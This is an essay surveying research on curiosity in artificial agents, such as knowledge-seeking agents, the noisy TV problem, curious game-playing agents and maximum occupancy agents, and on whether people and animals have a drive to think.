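| Tossing a coin that we know is fair | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A perfect test between two equally likely hypotheses | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The same test, if it is right three times in four | 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Tossing a coin that is equally likely to be fair or two-headed | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.5 |

In the last case, tails comes up a quarter of the time and proves that the coin is fair, which gives one bit of information. Heads comes up three quarters of the time and only raises the probability of a two-headed coin from 1/2 to 2/3, which gives 0.08 bits. The average gain per flip is 0.31 bits.

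Suppose a screen shows one of 1,024 equally likely patterns of dots every second. Each pattern carries ten bits of surprise, however long the agent has been watching. An agent that seeks surprise will therefore prefer the screen to almost anything else in its world and never tire of it, while one that seeks information will lose interest once it is sure that the patterns are random. Orseau's 2011 agents sought surprise. That is harmless in a world without chance, where anything surprising also teaches the agent something, but *AIXIjs* (2017) explains that in a noisy world these agents would watch a detuned television forever.

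An agent that gets a reward whenever its predictions are wrong has the same problem, because even perfect knowledge of the screen wouldn't let it predict the next pattern.

### What happens when there is nothing left to learn

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested approximate versions of these agents in small simulated mazes. The standard maze was a ten-by-ten grid of tiles, and at each step an agent could sense only whether the neighbouring tiles were walls. One tile was a dispenser that gave a large reward three times in four. A reward-maximising agent should find the dispenser and stay there. The information-seeking agent found it early, left to continue exploring, and had discovered more than 90% of the maze after 440 steps.

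The agent behaved this way when it started out unsure what was on each tile. In another version, it knew the layout of the maze and was unsure only which tile held the dispenser. With 100 possible tiles, it had at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, to learn. Once it had found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn, so all its options had equal value and it wandered at random, much like the football manager who wants to optimise but doesn't care about any result.

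The surprise-seekers stayed at the dispenser in this version because whether it would pay out was the only thing they couldn't predict. They would have been equally drawn to a machine that issued fines at random, so an observer would have been wrong to conclude that they wanted the reward.

The agents had the same drive in both versions but behaved differently because the researchers had given them different lists of hypotheses. *AIXIjs* lists independence from arbitrary rewards as an advantage of knowledge-seeking agents, since knowledge is an objective quantity "up to a choice of model class and prior". That exception is quite large, because the choice of hypotheses determines what there is to be curious about.

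An agent that starts with a finite amount of uncertainty can't expect to gain more information than that, however long it lives. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, use this fact to prove that their "inquisitive" agent explores less and less. They count this as a success because their agent wants reward and explores only to find out how to get it. An agent that wants only knowledge would gradually lose its reasons to choose one action over another. Some doubts may remain forever, such as whether emeralds will turn blue after next Tuesday, but the agent has no reason to act on a doubt it can't investigate. A larger world would take longer to exhaust, and in one as big as ours the agent might never get near this point.

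### Does wanting to learn keep an agent alive?

A knowledge-seeker that avoids traps seems to have something like a wish to survive. This is an instrumental goal of the kind Omohundro described, since an agent that is stuck or destroyed can't learn much more. Presumably a knowledge-seeker can avoid only the dangers its beliefs lead it to expect. Someone who finds an unfamiliar mushroom may have no way to learn whether it is poisonous except by eating it.

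*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves something similar about agents that want reward. If an agent is certain to end up acting as well as possible in any world a computer could simulate, it can never stop trying things, because the world might always contain something better. Assuming, roughly, that the agent can't get near-perfect rewards forever, every event must either happen at some point or become impossible for the agent to bring about. This includes the agent's own destruction, so it either gets destroyed or becomes so restricted that it couldn't destroy itself if it tried.

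The theorem doesn't apply to an agent designed to meet a weaker guarantee. The three researchers describe one that leaves exploration to a mentor and learns to do at least as well as the mentor. But the agent's safety then comes from the mentor's knowledge, and its own curiosity contributes little.

### Playing games without a score

Ideal knowledge-seekers need far too much computation to play an ordinary video game, so researchers have used rougher measures of curiosity. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) trained an agent that earned a reward whenever it failed to predict the result of its own actions. As it got better at predicting one part of a game, that part gave it less reward, so it had a reason to go somewhere else.

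If the player had tried to predict every pixel, leaves moving in a breeze would have kept it occupied forever. To prevent this, the researchers trained a second network to infer which button the player had pressed from the screen images before and after each move. This network needs to represent only what is relevant to the player's own actions, and the player was rewarded only for errors in predicting those features. With curiosity alone, it got through a significant part of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* In a maze from the game *Doom*, it learned to walk along corridors without bumping into the walls.

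The following year, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested curious players in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. The researchers recorded the score but never gave it to the players. In 75% of the Atari games, players that used Pathak's kind of features scored higher than a player pressing buttons at random. That is a low bar, but some did much better. In *Breakout*, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as the game goes on, so a curious player has a reason to keep hitting them. A curious Mario player, with 2,048 copies of the game running at once, discovered 11 levels and some secret rooms, and defeated bosses.

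A version of *Pong*, a simple form of table tennis, suggests that these players aren't trying to win, even though they look as if they are. When Burda and colleagues put curious players on both sides, the rallies grew so long that they broke the program running the game. Players trying to win would have tried to make each other miss, but these players apparently found long rallies more interesting.

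In some games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, curious agents did worse than random ones. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works so well in other games because designers build them to lead players from one new thing to the next. If so, much of what looks like a goal produced by curiosity comes from the game's designer. Suppose *Breakout* were changed so that each broken brick took away a point. A curious agent that never saw the score would play exactly as before, losing a point with every brick it broke.

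### What else the researchers supplied

Burda and colleagues removed the signal that a game is over, because it can reveal what the designer wants. In *Breakout*, a player can get a high score just by trying to stay in the game as long as possible. Their curious players learned to avoid dying anyway, because death sent them back to the start, which they already knew too well to find interesting. In a game where death led to a new level, the same curiosity would give them a reason to die. In the standard version of the *Doom* maze that Pathak and colleagues used, an episode ended when the player found a vest, so the rules singled out the vest even without a reward for finding it.

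The choice of features mattered even more. Players that tried to predict the raw image did badly in every environment. Surprisingly, features from a network with random, untrained connections worked nearly as well as Pathak's, and players using them beat random play in 70% of the Atari games. Pathak's features seemed to carry over better to new levels of Mario. In each case, someone had to choose what the players would be curious about before they could start exploring.

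Burda and colleagues also built the noisy screen, a television in a maze of nine rooms, and gave the agents a button that changed the channel at random. The agents also got a reward for reaching the last room, so this wasn't a test of curiosity alone. Agents without curiosity never found that room, while curious agents in a maze with no television usually learned to reach it every time. Adding the television slowed this learning drastically, although some agents eventually reached the room.

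Pathak's method filters out leaves, which the player can't affect. A television is harder to filter out if the player controls it, because the picture depends on the player's actions. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) confirmed that players using Pathak's features get stuck on such a television. It proposes that a player should also estimate how much of its error is due to noise that learning can't remove, which in effect shifts its drive from surprise back towards information. In *Space Invaders* and Mario, players that did this coped far better with the television than similar players that didn't, and did about as well when there was no television.

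### Moving for the sake of moving

Another proposal gives up on learning as the aim. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, suggest that agents act to keep as many different futures as possible in use. According to their "maximum occupancy principle", an agent in state s maximises

V(s) = E Σ γ<sup>t</sup> × [α × H(actions at time t) + β × H(next states at time t)].

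H is the same measure of unpredictability as before, E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ scales down later steps. The weights α and β set how much the agent values varying its actions and landing in unpredictable states, respectively. This is closer to a drive to stay active than a drive to learn, because knowing a room perfectly doesn't make it any less attractive to the agent.

The researchers compared three agents in an arena with four rooms and food in a corner of each. Every step used a unit of energy, and an agent with none left could no longer move. An agent that wanted food spent most of its time near one source. An agent that moved at random soon starved. The occupancy agent stored up energy and visited all four rooms, but when its energy was low it went straight to the nearest food with hardly any variation. It looked hungry, although food had no value in its objective.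 *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes this as an inversion of the traditional picture, in which curiosity evolved to help animals get rewards, because here rewards help the agent to go on exploring.

Related agents made a cart with a pole on it "dance" and played something like hide-and-seek with a predator. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas, 2026) extends the principle to agents that can't observe everything about their situation. These agents switch between looking for food and exploring, depending on their energy levels and beliefs. Unlike agents in active inference, they need no prior preferences.

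This is probably the best artificial example of varied behaviour from one simple drive. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues argue that it also avoids an arbitrary choice, since the designer of a robot vacuum cleaner has to decide whether to reward it for the weight or volume of dust, while an occupancy agent needs no reward. But their agent depends just as heavily on the list of actions available in each state. In the arena it usually had nine, which are worth up to log₂ 9, or 3.2 bits, per step. In the main test β was zero, so only the variety of its actions counted. If we gave it a room with 100 unconnected switches, it could get 6.6 bits per step by flicking them at random, so it would stay there except when it needed to eat.

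Whether the agent tries to survive also depends on its list of actions. It avoids death because the researchers gave dead agents only one action, staying put, which is worth nothing. If a dead agent still had nine actions, all with no effect, it would get 3.2 bits per step forever, and the living agent would have no reason to look for food. The researchers' rule is sensible, but it means they had already described death as a loss of options before the agent began to avoid it.

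### Agents that set their own goals

Unlike the agents described so far, some that researchers have built choose goals in the way that a person decides to learn the piano. They do this by practising whatever they are getting better at. For example, a robot cook that can attempt three dishes would practise any whose success rate has risen since last week.

| Goal | Last week | This week | Progress |
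|---|---|---|---|
| Boil an egg | 98% | 98% | 0 |
| Make an omelette | 30% | 55% | 25 points |
| Bake a soufflé | 0% | 0% | 0 |

An agent whose only drive is to learn will practise a skill, such as making omelettes, until it stops improving. It will then move on, perhaps to soufflés if its new skill with eggs has put them within reach. It won't keep watching a screen of random noise, because it never gets any better at predicting it. Pathak and colleagues knew of this idea in 2017, but wrote that nobody had a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress.

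*MAGELLAN* (2025) describes a way for agents built on language models to choose what to practise by predicting their progress on each goal. The goals are sentences, and the agent learns how they are related in meaning to make its predictions. For example, if it has been improving at omelettes, it can guess that it would also improve at frittatas. Earlier methods either couldn't cope with large numbers of goals or needed experts to sort the goals into groups. With this method, the agent mastered every goal in a very large set.

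That is impressive learning, but a less impressive source of goals. The agent decided which goals to work on and when, but the set of possible goals existed before it started. An agent that eventually masters everything in the set doesn't favour any of it in the long run. If "burn the omelette" were also on the robot cook's list, the robot would practise that too, for as long as it was improving.

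### Are any of these goals final?

An ideal knowledge-seeker's only final goal is information, and it wants everything else as a means to that. If we gave it a map of the maze that it knew was accurate, it would stop wanting to visit the unexplored tiles. Its drive to learn is itself a utility function. Aslanides and colleagues point out that, in code, their knowledge-seekers differ from the reward-seeking agent only in their utility functions. If we put a minus sign in front of information gain, the same planner would work out how to learn as little as possible. These agents therefore fit the orthogonality thesis very well.

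The robot cook has one standard for choosing goals and another for pursuing them. It chooses omelettes because it is getting better at making them, but while it is cooking, its aim is to produce an omelette. Schmidtz drew much the same distinction for Kate the surgeon. But Kate goes on caring about surgery after she has chosen it, and would presumably still care if her skills stopped improving, whereas the robot stops choosing omelettes as soon as it can no longer get better at them.

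Curiosity might still produce lasting goals through habit. If Burda and colleagues stopped training a *Breakout* player and removed its curiosity reward, its network would still respond to the screen as it had learned to, so it would presumably keep hitting bricks. That wouldn't show that it wanted to hit them, any more than Allport's rats showed that they wanted to scratch. We could find out more by disabling its usual method, for example by reversing the controls, and letting it learn from what happened without any reward. If it found a new way to hit the bricks, we would have some evidence that a drive to learn had given it a goal that no longer depended on that drive. The content of the goal would still come from the game, and a copy of the player trained on *Pong* might have acquired the goal of keeping rallies going instead.

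## Do people and animals have a drive to think?

Researchers can read the objective of a curious *Breakout*-playing program in its code, but they have to infer the desires of people and other animals from their choices and feelings. "A drive to think" could also mean several things. A man waiting for the result of a hospital scan wants information, though he needn't think hard to get it. A woman doing a sudoku may enjoy the mental effort without caring which number goes where. Someone who wonders why he snapped at his sister wants his own conduct to make sense, the desire Velleman attributes to every agent.

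### Wanting information that changes nothing

People and animals can usually use information, so to show that they want it for its own sake, an experimenter has to offer information they can't use. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, did this with two rhesus monkeys. A monkey chose one of two coloured targets on a screen by looking at it, and a few seconds later it got either a big or a small drink of water. The two sizes were equally likely whichever colour it chose. After one colour, the monkey saw a symbol that showed which drink was coming, and after the other it saw a meaningless one. One monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time, and the other nearly always.

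Perhaps the information helped the monkeys enjoy the water more, for example by letting them tense their cheeks in time. To rule this out, a second experiment always told the monkeys the size of the drink well in advance, and let them choose only whether to learn it at once or a little later. They still preferred to know at once. The researchers also recorded 47 neurons that probably release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from rewards. The neurons that responded to news of a big drink also responded when the monkey learned that information was coming.

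Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka leave open why the monkeys valued information. The monkeys may have enjoyed looking forward to a big drink. Suppose that seeing the big-drink symbol is worth 8 to a monkey, the small-drink symbol 1, and a meaningless symbol 4. The informative colour is then worth 4.5 on average, so the monkey will choose it even if it has no interest in knowing anything. *The value of what's to come* supports a similar explanation in people by linking their preference for advance information to brain activity that tracks the pleasure of anticipation.

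That explanation works less well for bad news. Lau, Sakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, studied people's strong urge to find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently, even though the answer can make them regret their choice. So some of the wish for information seems to come from curiosity.

The monkeys' information was about water, which they already wanted. The secret of a magic trick is a better test, because it has no obvious connection with anything else a person wants. In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) asked 32 people not to eat beforehand, then showed them videos of magic tricks and pictures of food. After each video or picture, a wheel of fortune showed the odds of winning a gamble, which ranged from about 17% to 83%. Participants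 who gambled and won might learn the secret or get the food, but if they lost they could expect an electric shock.

People gambled more often when they were more curious. A one-unit rise in curiosity on the statistical model's scale roughly tripled the odds of gambling, and so did a one-unit rise in desire for the food. Curiosity didn't seem to make people overconfident, because in a follow-up with 29 people, their estimates of their chances hardly varied with their curiosity. Among 61 other people, who made their choices in a brain scanner, desire for the food had a stronger effect than curiosity.

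These results are good evidence that people want some information for its own sake, enough to take a risk for it. But participants gambled less often as the risk of a shock increased, so their dislike of shocks could outweigh their curiosity. This curiosity therefore differs from Land's will to think, which is supposed to yield to no other value.

### Choosing what to learn

The secret of a magic trick can satisfy someone's curiosity in a minute, but curiosity has to keep people working at something for longer if it is to produce lasting goals. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) gave 382 people 250 turns each to divide as they liked among four games. In each game, they guessed which of two foods a cartoon monster preferred. Three games had rules that players could work out from the monsters' appearance, and in the fourth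 the answers were random. Everyone received a dollar, however well they did.

About half of the participants knew they would be tested, and they spent 37% of their turns on the random game, where there was nothing to learn. The others, who had not been told to learn, spent 33% of their turns on the easiest game. Even so, nearly a third of them mastered all three learnable games.

Ten and colleagues then tried to predict each person's choices from how often the person had recently guessed right in each game and how much that success rate had changed. The second quantity is learning progress, which the robot cook used to decide what to practise. For more than 70% of people, the best model used both quantities. People therefore seem to track their own progress without anyone asking them to.

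But people can keep track of their progress without seeking it. In the group without a test, the weight that people gave to progress averaged only 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.64, so many of them probably tended to leave a game when they were getting better at it. Of those who did seek progress, 64% mastered all three games, compared with 35% of those who mainly chose whatever they were getting wrong.

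Young children also seem to care about progress in learning. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 102 four-year-olds guessed where characters were hiding in a touchscreen game. The children tended to choose characters that were new to them or whose hiding places they were getting better at predicting.

### Gopnik's drive to explain

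The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks that people have a drive to find causal explanations. In an essay in the book *Explanation and Cognition*, she argues that explanation is to forming theories what orgasm is to reproduction, as a review of the book puts it. People often have sex only for pleasure, but the pleasure helps explain why they have children. Similarly, a girl who asks why the moon follows the car may want only the satisfaction of an answer, but by asking many such questions she builds a theory of how the world works.

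Cognition and Culture's *Explanations as orgasms* describes Gopnik's two feelings about explanation. The "hmm" of curiosity starts the search for an explanation, and the "aha" of finding one ends it. The commentary supports Gopnik's claim that psychologists have neglected these feelings, but questions the further view that children are little scientists. One can accept that there is a drive to find explanations without accepting that view. *Explanation-Seeking Curiosity in Childhood* also treats children's wish for explanations as a drive.

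Gopnik compares the drive to explain to the sex drive, which is one drive among several. The comparison suggests that the drive to explain is also one among several, so it doesn't support deriving all goals from that drive. People can also feel the satisfaction of finding an explanation without gaining understanding. For example, someone may have an "aha" moment when they become convinced, wrongly, that the moon landings were faked.

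### Alone with one's thoughts

*Just think* (Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues, 2014) reported 11 studies in which people spent 6 to 15 minutes alone in a room with only their thoughts, and typically didn't enjoy it. This may be evidence against a drive to think, since people with such a drive might be expected to enjoy having nothing else to do. In the best-known study, participants could press a button to give themselves an electric shock during their 15 minutes alone. Of the 42 who had said they would pay to avoid another shock, 18 pressed it at least once (12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women).

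Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, re-examined the data and disagreed. Most of the 42 participants never pressed the button. People in the earlier studies rated their time alone 5.2 on average, on a nine-point scale whose midpoint meant "somewhat enjoyable". They enjoyed other activities more, but they had chosen those activities themselves, such as television and video games, and someone can prefer television to thinking without finding thinking unpleasant. Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied in *Would you fund this movie?* that they too had expected people to enjoy thinking, and were surprised that people didn't enjoy it much, even with time to choose what to think about.

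The two sides disagree mainly about whether "somewhat enjoyable" is a good score or a poor one, and less about the data. But the critics explain the shocks better. When the researchers asked the 18 people why they had pressed the button, 14 mentioned curiosity or interest, even though they had all felt the shock before, and only 4 mentioned boredom. In a later set of experiments, *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, people could choose among four types of shock, and a large majority tried all four. Fewer people shocked themselves when they had been able to try each strength beforehand. The shocks are therefore better evidence that people want information than that they can't stand thinking.

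### Does hard thinking feel bad?

People's minds wandered a great deal in those studies, so they are better evidence about daydreaming than about hard thought. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) combined 170 studies of hard thought, in which 4,670 people did 358 tasks such as flying a simulator or finding their way through a virtual railway station. After each task, people rated how hard they had to work and how irritated, stressed or discouraged they had felt. On scales of 0 to 100, each extra point of effort went with 0.85 points more bad feeling on average.

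This pattern held for people with and without a university education and for varied and repetitive tasks, though it was weaker in studies from Asia. David and colleagues conclude that mental effort is inherently unpleasant. However, the average score for bad feeling was only 35, so most of the tasks can't have been very unpleasant. The figures also compare group averages, so they don't show that effort causes bad feeling in any one person.

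Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, object that the question about effort measures how difficult a task is, not how intensely people think. Someone might have to work hard just because the instructions are confusing. They add that the tasks may not have included any thinking that people chose to do on their own. *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports* gives this objection some support, finding that the effort a task requires tends to go with bad feelings, while the effort people choose to put in tends to go with good ones. David and colleagues found that effort felt just as bad in tasks that left people free to make their own decisions, but deciding how to do an experimenter's task is different from choosing to do it.

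David and colleagues suggest that the millions of people who play chess do so despite the effort, for rewards such as winning and a feeling of mastery. This is hard to test because the feeling of mastery may depend on the effort. A crossword solver who copied the answers, for example, would have nothing to feel proud of.

People also differ in how much they like to think. Psychologists measure this "need for cognition" by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "I prefer my life to be filled with puzzles I must solve." In a 1983 experiment that David and colleagues describe, high scorers remembered more of a text's arguments on a surprise test, which suggests they had thought harder while reading. High scorers also enjoyed mental tasks more in some studies, but not in others. What this scale measures would be a poor basis for everyone's goals, because someone who hates puzzles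 may be as devoted to their garden and children as anyone else.

### Which of these do the theories need?

A drive to think doesn't have to make thinking pleasant. A historian can want to know who forged a letter and still hate the weeks in the archive. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* found that people were just as curious about an answer when they expected to spend more time and effort getting it. So even if David and colleagues are right about effort, this does little to undermine any of the philosophical theories.

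Active inference implies that agents want information, since expected free energy rewards information gain. The experiments fit that part of the theory well, but they don't test its claim that wanting a drink consists of predicting that you will have one. A developmental derivation works only if curiosity lasts long enough to turn into something else, as it did for the girl who took radios apart. Ten and colleagues come closest to studying this, but their experiment took at most an hour. Curiosity isn't enough for Spinoza's or Land's derivation, because each describes a mind that puts one thing first, which is understanding for Spinoza and intelligence for Land.

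Velleman's theory requires people to want their own conduct to make sense, and none of these experiments measured that. Someone can be curious about quantum physics and have no interest in why he never phones his mother. The people who shocked themselves could explain it by their curiosity, but they did so only when asked, so we can't tell whether they cared about having an explanation. A direct test would offer people two equally attractive actions, only one of which they could explain to themselves.

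### Hunger, pain and attachment

Even if every person and every monkey is curious, their other motives needn't depend on curiosity. In the experiments with magic tricks and food, people who accepted either kind of gamble showed more activity in the striatum, a part of the brain involved in reward. This shared activity doesn't show that one motive comes from the other, because the same brain region can serve separate motives. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka found that a monkey's preference for information had no clear relation to how strongly its neurons responded to news about water.

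Hunger seems to motivate animals independently of curiosity. In *A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict*, fruit flies could reach yeast only by crossing an area that gave them electric shocks. Flies that had gone without food for 24 hours were more willing to cross than well-fed flies. Both groups could have learned the same things by crossing, so a wish to learn doesn't explain the difference. If anything, curiosity may depend partly on hunger, since Kamath, Lodder and colleagues (2025) report that hunger affects how animals explore.

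Pain doesn't look like a form of mental discomfort either. In *Don't Think Too Hard* (Vogel, Otto and Roy, 2019), 39 people chose between painful heat and a demanding mental task. They accepted the pain more often as the task got harder, so they could evidently weigh one against the other. But in *Forced choices reveal a trade-off between cognitive effort and physical pain* (Vogel, Savelson and colleagues, 2020), pain and effort had different effects on how long people took to decide, which suggests that people don't avoid them in quite the same way. Understanding a pain also doesn't remove the wish to be rid of it. A dentist with toothache may know exactly what is wrong and still want the pain to stop.

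None of these experiments concerned attachment, but ordinary experience gives little reason to trace it to a drive to learn. A frightened child runs to her mother, whom she already knows well, even though she could learn far more from a stranger. A drive to predict could explain why children prefer familiar people, who are easier to predict, but it doesn't easily explain why a child whose mother is moody and unreliable usually still wants her rather than the neighbour who does the same thing every day.
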